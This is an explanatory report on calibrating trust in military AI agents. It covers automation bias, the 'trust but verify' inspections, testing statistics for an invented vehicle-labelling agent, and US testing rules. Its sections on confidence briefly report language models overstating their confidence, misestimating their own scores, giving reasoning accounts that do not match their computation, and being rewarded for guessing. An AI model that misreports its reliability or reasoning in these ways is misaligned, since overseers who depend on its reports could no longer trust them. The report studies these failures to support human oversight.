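# Trust Calibration in Human-Agent Military Teams: Testing, Verification and "Trust but Verify"

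## What it means to trust a military AI agent to the right degree

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. The idea developed around autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, and armed forces now need it for artificial intelligence. Staffs use AI models to label drone imagery and draft plans, and the US Air Force is flight-testing uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. In each case, someone has to decide whether to act on the system's output. People who accept every output will eventually act on a bad one, but if they reject everything, they get no benefit from a system that may be better than they are at part of the job.

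An agent here is an AI system that has some freedom in how it pursues a task over several steps or produces judgements a team acts on. In a human-agent team, people and one or more agents depend on each other's work to complete a mission.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies survey of research written with military operations in mind, opens its chapter on trust with the same definition. Vulnerability matters in this definition because nobody needs to trust a system whose mistakes have no consequences.

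An agent's trustworthiness is how well it performs a given task in given conditions. Its operating conditions are the range of inputs, places and circumstances for which someone has tested it. Outside that range, its trustworthiness is unknown, but not necessarily low. Reliance is a person acting on the agent's output or lack of output. The second kind is easy to overlook, but a watch officer who does not look because there was no alert has relied on the agent as much as one who follows its advice.

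The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows how trust and reliance can fail to match a system's trustworthiness. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The malfunction made the system less trustworthy, but the crew's trust apparently did not change, and they continued to rely on the system by not intervening. Lee and See also describe the opposite failure, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

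A person's reliance on automation can also differ from their trust in it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. A log of accepted recommendations is therefore weak evidence of how much a staff trusts its agent, and a questionnaire about trust does little to predict how the staff will act during operations.

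### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe appropriate trust. It is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, good calibration is the diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

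Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. For example, an agent that transcribes radio intercepts might get 95% of words right on a clear signal and 60% in static. If half the traffic is clear, its average is about 78%. A listener who always expects 78% is calibrated on average but trusts the clear transcripts too little and the noisy ones too much.

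Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts or distrusts a particular function or mode rather than the system as a whole. An officer might accept a language model's summary of an order but still redo its fuel arithmetic. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment. The *Royal Majesty* crew's trust lacked temporal specificity because they trusted the navigation system on a day when it did not deserve it, even if it had on other days.

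Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's trustworthiness on each task. Justified trust is calibrated trust based on evidence the person could cite. A commander who trusts a good agent out of habit is calibrated only by luck, and that trust may become misplaced if the next software update makes the agent less reliable.

Lee and See sort the evidence into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). Test results are evidence of performance. The sources, intermediate steps, assumptions and confidence that an agent shows with its answer are evidence of process. According to Lee and See, trust based on several of these kinds of evidence tends to be sturdier than trust based on one, although the studies they cite for this concern trust between people.

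Choosing sceptical operators may not produce good calibration. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this explanation needs more research.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies report conflicting findings on whether it improves joint performance, and explain that it makes no difference when the person's and the automation's performance are highly correlated. If an analyst and an agent both misread the same images, knowing that the agent is weak on those images does not help, because the analyst has no better reading to use instead. Calibration helps when the two fail on different cases. In the same chapter, the National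 Academies also point out that relying on an agent that does a task worse than a person can be the right choice if it frees the person for something more important.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard terms for relying on automation wrongly predate Lee and See's review. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four relations between people and automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which appears as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the condition being detected is, and when it is rare enough, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

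Abuse, the fourth, occurs when designers build and managers introduce automation without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A headquarters arguably commits abuse when it fields an agent and assigns an analyst to watch its output for hours for a rare mistake. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so some of what looks like an operator's fault began with procurement decisions.

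The US Army took up the scheme early. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, started from the finding that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

In a single decision, over-reliance means acting on the agent's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Only a pattern over many decisions can show that trust is miscalibrated. If an agent is right 95 times in 100, even a sensible person will go along with some of its five errors.

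Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The *Royal Majesty* grounding looks like an error of omission. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the bias in its most extreme form, as deference to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when the person knows it is the better guide.

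### The inspections behind "trust but verify"

Testing and verification are two ways to find out whether an agent deserves trust. Testing measures the agent's performance on prepared cases, before anyone relies on it or after someone has changed it. Verification checks a particular output during use against evidence that does not come from the agent. Military writers often conflate the two under the Cold War slogan "trust but verify", whose history helps to distinguish them.

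"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that rhymes in the original (*doveryai, no proveryai*). Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia who briefed President Reagan from 1984, told PRI (2014) that she taught it to him shortly before his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Reagan used it often. When he repeated it at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, Gorbachev interrupted, "You repeat that at every meeting," according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1987).

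According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians*, the line did much to placate conservatives at home who had deep reservations about the treaty. They thought it unwise to trust Moscow, so they were presumably persuaded by the word "verify".

The "verify" half relied on extensive procedures. The treaty obliged both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the process began at the signing, when the two governments exchanged the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of everything the treaty limited. They also agreed to update the figures every six months.

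In 1988 American and Soviet teams carried out baseline inspections to compare the declared data with what was at the sites. Afterwards, each side could visit declared and formerly declared facilities at short notice and confirm base closures and the destruction of the missiles. The United States could also watch the gates of certain Soviet missile plants continuously for up to 13 years. These plants made a permitted missile with a stage that looked from outside like part of a banned one. The Soviet Union gained a similar right at the American plant that had produced the Pershing's rocket motor. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles.

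With an AI agent, as in arms control, the source of the evidence matters most. American inspectors checked Soviet declarations by counting missiles on Soviet soil. An agent's answer is also a claim, as are its confidence score and explanation. These may help the checker decide what to look for, as the declared data did, but the check itself needs another source, such as a second sensor, a map, or a person with a view of the road.

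Much of the sequence also applies to AI agents. A test record with stated operating conditions corresponds to the declared data, and it needs updating whenever the agent changes. Closely examining a sample of outputs resembles the short-notice visit, since neither lets the party being checked choose what the checker sees. When an agent's action cannot be undone, a person can be present for that one step, as the inspectors were for the destruction of missiles.

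The comparison fails in other ways. Missiles can be counted and do not change, but an agent may produce thousands of outputs a day, and its accuracy may depend on the haze. A crew may have only seconds to check an output and no second sensor, whereas inspectors had weeks to prepare. The treaty also guarded against a rival with reasons to cheat, and most of an agent's errors involve no motive. Some people also object to the slogan because they think anyone who verifies does not really trust.

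The treaty's history shows how inspection evidence can become outdated. Inspections were to run through the three years of elimination and for ten years after, until 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and formally withdrew in 2019. By 2013, the newest on-site evidence from the treaty was about twelve years old, though fresh inspections might not have saved the treaty.

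### Perry's triad for language models

The fullest recent military use of the slogan for AI is *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper from the US Air Force's Air University. Michael Perry, an officer who spent most of his career flying special operations aircraft, asks when a commander should trust a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). He proposes judging one roughly as the military judges a junior lieutenant, on character, competence and control.

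Character covers the model's ethical judgements, fairness and safety (its resistance to producing harmful content). Competence covers truthfulness, privacy and robustness (whether the model still performs well when the input is garbled or unfamiliar). Control covers whether people can understand how the model reached a recommendation, trace it to its inputs, and say who is accountable for it. Perry insists that trust depends on context, which Lee and See would call specificity. He trusts his dog, for example, not to take food from the table while he is in the room.

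To demonstrate the scheme, Perry took published results from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, for thirteen models and gave each measure a weight between 0.8 and 1.5. Perry gave the heaviest weights to factual knowledge and to staying accurate when given misleading prompts, and the lightest to privacy, partly because military networks already protect secrets. Models from OpenAI and Meta scored highest.

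The ranking deserves less confidence than the scheme. Perry did not multiply the scores by the weights, because the measures use scales too different to add up. The weights therefore record his priorities, and he acknowledges that the final order is a matter of judgement. The models include GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, and an officer choosing a model in 2026 has other models to choose from. Most importantly, TrustLLM has no data on control, the part of the triad closest to verification. Perry proposes measuring how well a model explains itself and how well its recommendations trace back to their inputs, but neither measure exists yet. His ranking therefore covers only character and competence on prepared cases, which is testing.

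Perry argues that in fast operations a commander must trust that the model has been properly vetted and cannot wait for it to explain its output, so explanations belong in training, testing and the review after the action. He is surely right that a crew under fire has no time to question the model. But his argument does not address checking a second sensor, which does not require asking the model for its reasons. If anything, Perry strengthens the case for the second sensor when he notes that models asked to reason aloud sometimes give an account that does not match what they computed.

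He argues less convincingly that a chatbot keeps people in control by its nature, because they write the prompts and interpret the answers. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had that kind of control for the whole 24 hours, and the ship still ran aground.

Perry ends by cautioning against treating language models as human-like advisers, calling them "powerful tools—not teammates". His comparison of the software to a lieutenant could undermine that caution. He uses the comparison as a source of criteria, and it works well enough for that, but Lee and See found much evidence that people respond to technology socially even without encouragement. An officer who hears that the software is like a lieutenant may start to extend it the goodwill that goes with the rank.

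### What is in use in 2026, and how the checks differ

How far to trust an AI system is now a practical question for much of the US military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by the following June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The platform began with Google's Gemini. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than 2 million users in a single week. These figures measure use and don't show how many users were right to believe what they read.

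Units also build their own agents on GenAI.mil and on the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor feeds and intelligence and helps identify possible targets. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the captain who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force says that an agent his team made with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the people who built the tools, and they measure speed. An error rate for the 90-second reports would be better evidence of how far to trust them. The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, are still in flight test.

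These systems produce different kinds of output, so people have to check them in different ways. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as vehicles in an image into types. Each label is right or wrong, and someone can usually find out which by inspecting the object itself. Classifiers are therefore the easiest agents to test, because testers can count their errors, and the easiest to verify, provided a second view of the object exists.

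A planning assistant produces text or options. Perry lists the jobs a language model could take on in the US joint planning process: summarising orders, generating courses of action, playing the enemy in a wargame, drafting annexes and tracking progress. Staff can check the facts in a plan, such as distances, fuel and unit locations, and can ask what assumptions it depends on, but no single observation shows that the plan was the right one. Conclusions drawn from many records are even harder to check. In the MeriTalk report, Garrett Lee, a sales executive in the security division of the technology company Broadcom, imagines an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to forecast which units will face readiness problems. "No single document contained that assessment," he says. Lee is worried about secrecy, but such a forecast is also hard to verify, because a checker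 must go back to the separate records and redo the inference.

When an agent can send a message, run a command on a network or turn an aircraft, the action has already happened by the time a person checks the output. Checks therefore have to start early, with limits on what the agent may do and approval for irreversible steps. People also need to watch the agent while it works and keep a log for later review. A single system might label a vehicle, propose a response and pass the order along. A crew that has watched it label vehicles correctly for a month has learned very little about whether to let it propose responses or pass along orders.

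## Testing how reliable the agent is

An armed force can measure an agent's trustworthiness for only one task at a time, so testing begins with a description of the task. The examples from here on use an invented agent, with invented figures, that labels vehicles in drone imagery as military or civilian. Another program first finds the vehicles and draws a box around each. The agent then labels each boxed vehicle and gives a confidence level for the label, from 50 to 100 percent. An analyst at a brigade headquarters uses the labels to decide which vehicles to examine more closely.

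### From the task to a usable result

Testers first write down the operating conditions. For the imagery agent, these might be daylight, clear air or light haze, a camera between 500 and 1,500 metres up, and roads through farmland. The conditions should match those in which the brigade intends to fly, since a good result over farmland doesn't show how well the agent will work over a city at night.

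Testers next choose the test cases. They need to know the right answer for every vehicle without relying on the agent, perhaps because they parked it there themselves. The images should also be new to the agent, because a model that has trained on its test images will score too well. An enemy will use whatever camouflage and decoys make the agent fail. A random sample of ordinary traffic contains neither, so testers also need a team that tries to fool the agent.

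Testers must set the acceptable error rate before the test, because once people have seen a result, they are tempted to decide it is good enough. The imagery agent needs two limits, one for missing a rocket launcher and one for mistaking a school bus for a military vehicle. A sensible starting point for these limits is the error rate of analysts working on the same images without the agent.

Testers then run the cases on the same version of the agent, with the same settings, that the brigade will use. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should run each case several times. For a planning assistant, experts should grade the plans without knowing which ones came from the agent. They will disagree with each other more than people do when identifying trucks. Testers should also run long tasks from end to end. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent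 of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

Finally, the testers state how the agent may be used, given the result. For the imagery agent, they might write that version 4 mislabelled 6 of 300 vehicles in daylight over farmland, that analysts may use its labels in those conditions to decide which vehicles to examine first, and that nobody has tested it at night, in snow or over towns. When someone summarises the result on a slide, the untested conditions are the detail they are most likely to leave out.

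### How much a test can show

An agent that labels 300 vehicles without a mistake could still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 cases without an error, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence. An agent with an error rate above that bound would label all 300 correctly less than one time in twenty.

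By the same rule, showing that an error rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A test that allows no errors also fails many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted 1 percent, would fail the 300-case test 78 percent of the time. Testers could instead use about 920 cases and allow up to four errors. This gives the same assurance that the error rate is below 1 percent, and the agent with the 0.5 percent rate would pass about half the time.

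Six errors in 300 give an observed error rate of 2 percent, and the standard exact method (the Clopper-Pearson interval) gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent for the true rate. If the brigade had set its limit at 3 percent, this test would not establish whether the agent met it.

These figures hold only if the cases are independent, and test images often are not. If the 300 images show only ten trucks, photographed 30 times each, and the agent gets either all or none of the images of a given truck right, the testers have only ten cases. Even if the agent gets all ten right, its error rate could still be about 26 percent. Dividing up the test also leaves fewer cases in each part. If 30 of the 300 vehicles were in haze and the agent got all of them right, its error rate in haze could still be nearly 10 percent.

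The figures also hold only for cases like those tested, and an enemy who studies the agent can raise its error rate by sending it more of the cases it gets wrong.

### Why one agent deserves two levels of trust

An analyst can't tell from a single error rate how far to believe a particular label. That depends on the agent's sensitivity and specificity, and on the base rate in the area. Sensitivity is the share of military vehicles that the agent labels military. Specificity is the share of civilian vehicles that it labels civilian. The base rate is the share of vehicles in the area that are military.

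Suppose a larger test, with 1,000 vehicles of each kind, shows that the agent's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent. The brigade then flies it over an area where 2 percent of vehicles are military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 200 are military and 9,800 are civilian, and the agent labels them as follows.

| Agent's label | Really military | Really civilian | Total | Share of labels that are right |
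|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Military" | 190 | 490 | 680 | 28% |
| "Civilian" | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 | 99.9% |

The agent correctly labels about 95 percent of military vehicles and about 95 percent of civilian ones, but only about 28 percent of the vehicles it labels "military" are military. Civilian vehicles are so common here that the 5 percent it mislabels outnumber the military vehicles it labels correctly.

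When the agent labels a vehicle "military", it is right only 28 percent of the time, but that is fourteen times the base rate of 2 percent, so an analyst should treat the label as a reason to look again. A "civilian" label is right 99.9 percent of the time and is usually safe to leave alone, though that figure slightly overstates the agent's skill because 98 percent of the vehicles were civilian to begin with. A program that labelled every vehicle "civilian" would score 98 percent overall, compared with the agent's 95, but would never find a launcher.

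How far a commander should trust the agent's labels depends on the share of vehicles that are military, which can change when the brigade moves. On the test set, which was half military, the agent's "military" and "civilian" labels were each right 95 percent of the time. On a road near the front where 30 percent of vehicles are military, the same agent's "military" labels are right 89 percent of the time and its "civilian" labels 98 percent. A commander who sees only the test report will expect both labels to be right 95 percent of the time everywhere.

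If only 2 percent of vehicles are military, it would be hard to retrain the agent so that 90 percent of its "military" labels are correct. Specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.8 percent with sensitivity unchanged. By the rule of three, demonstrating that specificity would require testing the agent on about 1,400 civilian vehicles without a single false "military" label.

### Whether the agent's confidence means anything

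If an agent gives a confidence level with each label, the analyst has another way to sort the labels, as long as those with higher confidence are more often correct. The agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches the agent's accuracy, so that 80 percent of the labels given with 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of the software, and an analyst can still trust well-calibrated software too much or too little.

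Testers check the agent's calibration with a reliability table, which groups its labels by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. This table covers the 2,000 vehicles in the invented agent's larger test.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 15 points |
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 90% | 5 points |
| 99% | 1,500 | 1,485 | 99% | 0 points |

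The expected calibration error reduces the table to one number. It is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the labels: 0.05 × 15 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.75 percentage points. This average is low even though the gap is largest for the labels where the analyst most needs an accurate confidence figure. When the agent states 70 percent confidence, it is right only 55 percent of the time. A low error also does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. An agent that attached "95 percent" to every label would have an error of zero here, because 95 percent of the labels are right, but it would not help the analyst find the doubtful ones.

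The accuracy of the agent's stated confidence also depends on the base rate. If a "military" label is 90 percent likely to be right on the half-military test set, its odds of being right are 9 to 1. In the brigade's area there are 49 civilian vehicles for every military one, so the odds fall to 9 to 49, or about 16 percent. A label that is 99 percent likely to be right in the test is about 67 percent likely to be right there. These figures assume that vehicles of each kind look the same in both places. Software can make the correction automatically, but only if someone enters the local base rate.

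Language models have a poor record of stating their confidence accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that calibration can get worse late in training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points during the training that turned it into an assistant.

The confidence a model states in words or numbers can be much further off. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues gave expert-level questions to the leading models of the time and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The models got most questions wrong while giving high confidence figures, and their calibration errors, on a related measure, were above 70 percentage points. The exam overstates the problem for ordinary work, because its makers kept only questions that leading models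 had failed, and newer models score much higher. Still, it shows that a model's stated confidence may be unreliable on questions near the limit of its ability.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer, Christie and colleagues asked people and AI models to estimate their scores before and after a task. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but people adjusted their estimates after doing badly and the models often did not. In one task, a version of Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right, so an analyst could not have used its estimate to judge how well it had done.

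Part of the cause may be how developers score models. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. Military testers could already use this method, setting the penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

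### Hard for people, easy for the agent, and the reverse

An AI agent that handles difficult cases may still fail on easy ones, so testers who try only the difficult cases to save effort can miss failures. This shortcut mostly works with people, since an officer who can plan a river crossing can also count the boats. But an AI model's skills depend on how it was built and what it learned from, and a task that is easy for a person may be hard for the model.

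How hard people find a task does not reliably predict whether an AI model will fail at it. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on seven simple visual tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. A person needs seconds for each. The models averaged about 58 percent, although they did well on standard tests of image understanding. Developers have since improved on such tasks. In July 2025, different, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where gifted students get nine hours for six problems.

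This weakens Perry's comparison of a language model to a junior lieutenant. Passing a hard course is good evidence that a lieutenant can handle easier duties, but the same inference isn't safe for a model. The test set therefore needs easy cases as well as hard ones. The imagery agent might use the wheels to distinguish two models of armoured carrier, which takes an analyst several minutes, and then label a combine harvester "military" because it is large and green. Any other function, such as counting the vehicles in a convoy, needs its own test.

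### What US rules require

The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must go through developmental testing, to check whether a system meets its design requirements, and operational testing, to check whether troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions.

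The evidence must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the time and area the commander intended. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and later changes to the system require further testing. Most autonomous weapons, other than those that defend bases, ships or vehicles, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review, but not the testing, in cases of urgent military need.

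The directive sets no acceptable error rate. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. Some vagueness is reasonable in a rule that covers everything from guided missiles to ship defences. But the directive leaves the most contestable step of the test, setting the limit, to people who may be under pressure to field the system.

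The directive might not apply to the imagery agent at all. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that labels pictures from an unarmed drone for an analyst, even if the analyst's report leads to an air strike. The directive would apply if a manufacturer put the same software in an armed drone to identify potential targets for its operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points to a similar gap for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions, because these agents do not clearly fit any of the directive's categories.

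Less strict rules cover what the directive leaves out. Under the department's 2020 ethical principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025.

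The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how far projects follow those tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which is partly good news because testing is meant to find risks. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage.

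On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. It also gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The department's directives website still carries the 2023 text. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance across varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. This distinction is useful to a tester because a test on the 300 farmland vehicles measures only reliability.

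The department has been more exact about software its developers write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a policy in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Such code must go through review and security testing at least similar to that for handwritten code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to anything safety-critical, and teams must record which models and versions they used.

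### The cuts to the operational test office

The services test their own systems. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work, approving operational test plans for major programs and reporting the results to Congress. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago amid concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

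On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order reduced it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

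The department has since reversed part of the cut. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one program that came off the list was the Army's new assault aircraft, which is meant to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

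Directive 3000.09 requires testing whether or not the office oversees a program. A program that leaves the list must therefore still be tested, but it loses outside review of its test plan. GAO also asks whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified programs and those on the Pentagon's faster acquisition track. Much military AI is likely to come from those two kinds of programs.

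### The case for fielding faster, and its limits

Further testing delays the use of an agent, and a test report doesn't show what analysts lose in the meantime. Say the brigade's analysts have time to examine 680 of the 10,000 vehicles. If they pick at random, they will find about 14 of the 200 military ones. If they examine the 680 that the agent labelled "military", they will find 190. Real analysts choose better than at random, but the agent would still greatly improve their work, even though 72 percent of its "military" labels are wrong.

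Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 builds this reasoning into policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals. They must also use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. The department issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers only defences against drones, where soldiers can die if a system arrives late, but its supporters could make the same argument for most military AI.

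Much of this is consistent with sound testing. A small test can justify a narrow, temporary use, and a test on 300 vehicles could reasonably be enough to start using the imagery agent as a sorting aid. Sharing results also saves effort, though a result from one desert base carries over to another only if the base rates and operating conditions match. The danger is that the agent's use will expand without new evidence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An approval based on an analyst rechecking every "military" label would not cover a system that acts on the label before the analyst checks it.

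Hegseth argued more broadly on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He has a point about AI in particular, since a two-year test is of no use if the developer replaces the model every few months. The cuts to the test office may also do less harm than critics fear. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

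Critics of the staff cuts answer that a second assessment keeps the people who make the first one honest. Warren wrote that the cuts would cost service members' lives. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that they make it harder to assure that AI-augmented systems will work as promised, and it questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs from companies that keep their systems proprietary. Neither has yet shown an AI failure that the missing staff would have caught, but the cuts are so recent that there has been little time for one to come to light.

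Less oversight is also unlikely to make fielding faster, because a program that discovers a fault late has to redo more work. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports a GAO finding that problems with testing and evaluation contribute to delays in getting weapons to troops. The article's headline calls for more testing, although the finding could also be read as a case for less. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and its subtitle suggests that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery.

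The Pentagon's newest idea is to test systems by using them in the field. Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, will scale or cut systems according to "competitions, exercises and combat performance", its leaders wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises with real units are better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration, but some kinds of error are hard to count in combat. If the imagery agent labels a launcher "civilian", the analyst moves on, and nobody may ever learn of the mistake. If it labels a farmer's truck "military" and someone destroys it, the wreck may not show what the truck was.

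Who runs the tests also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal to give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing. The command's testers would know the systems well and could work quickly, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to get those systems into use. A similar arrangement led Congress to create a separate test office.

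## Measuring whether people rely on the agent when they should

A test report shows how often an agent is right, but not whether analysts follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking people how much they trust a system, watching what they do with its advice, and scoring the decisions that person and system reach together. These methods can produce different results for the same person, and a commander who picks the wrong one may think an analyst is using good judgement when the analyst is only doing what the agent says.

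### What a trust questionnaire can measure

Questionnaires are the quickest method. In one of the best known, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system on a seven-point scale, some expressing trust and others suspicion. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements and separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs. Such ratings can reveal attitudes that behaviour hides, such as when a crew distrusts a system but uses it because they have no other.

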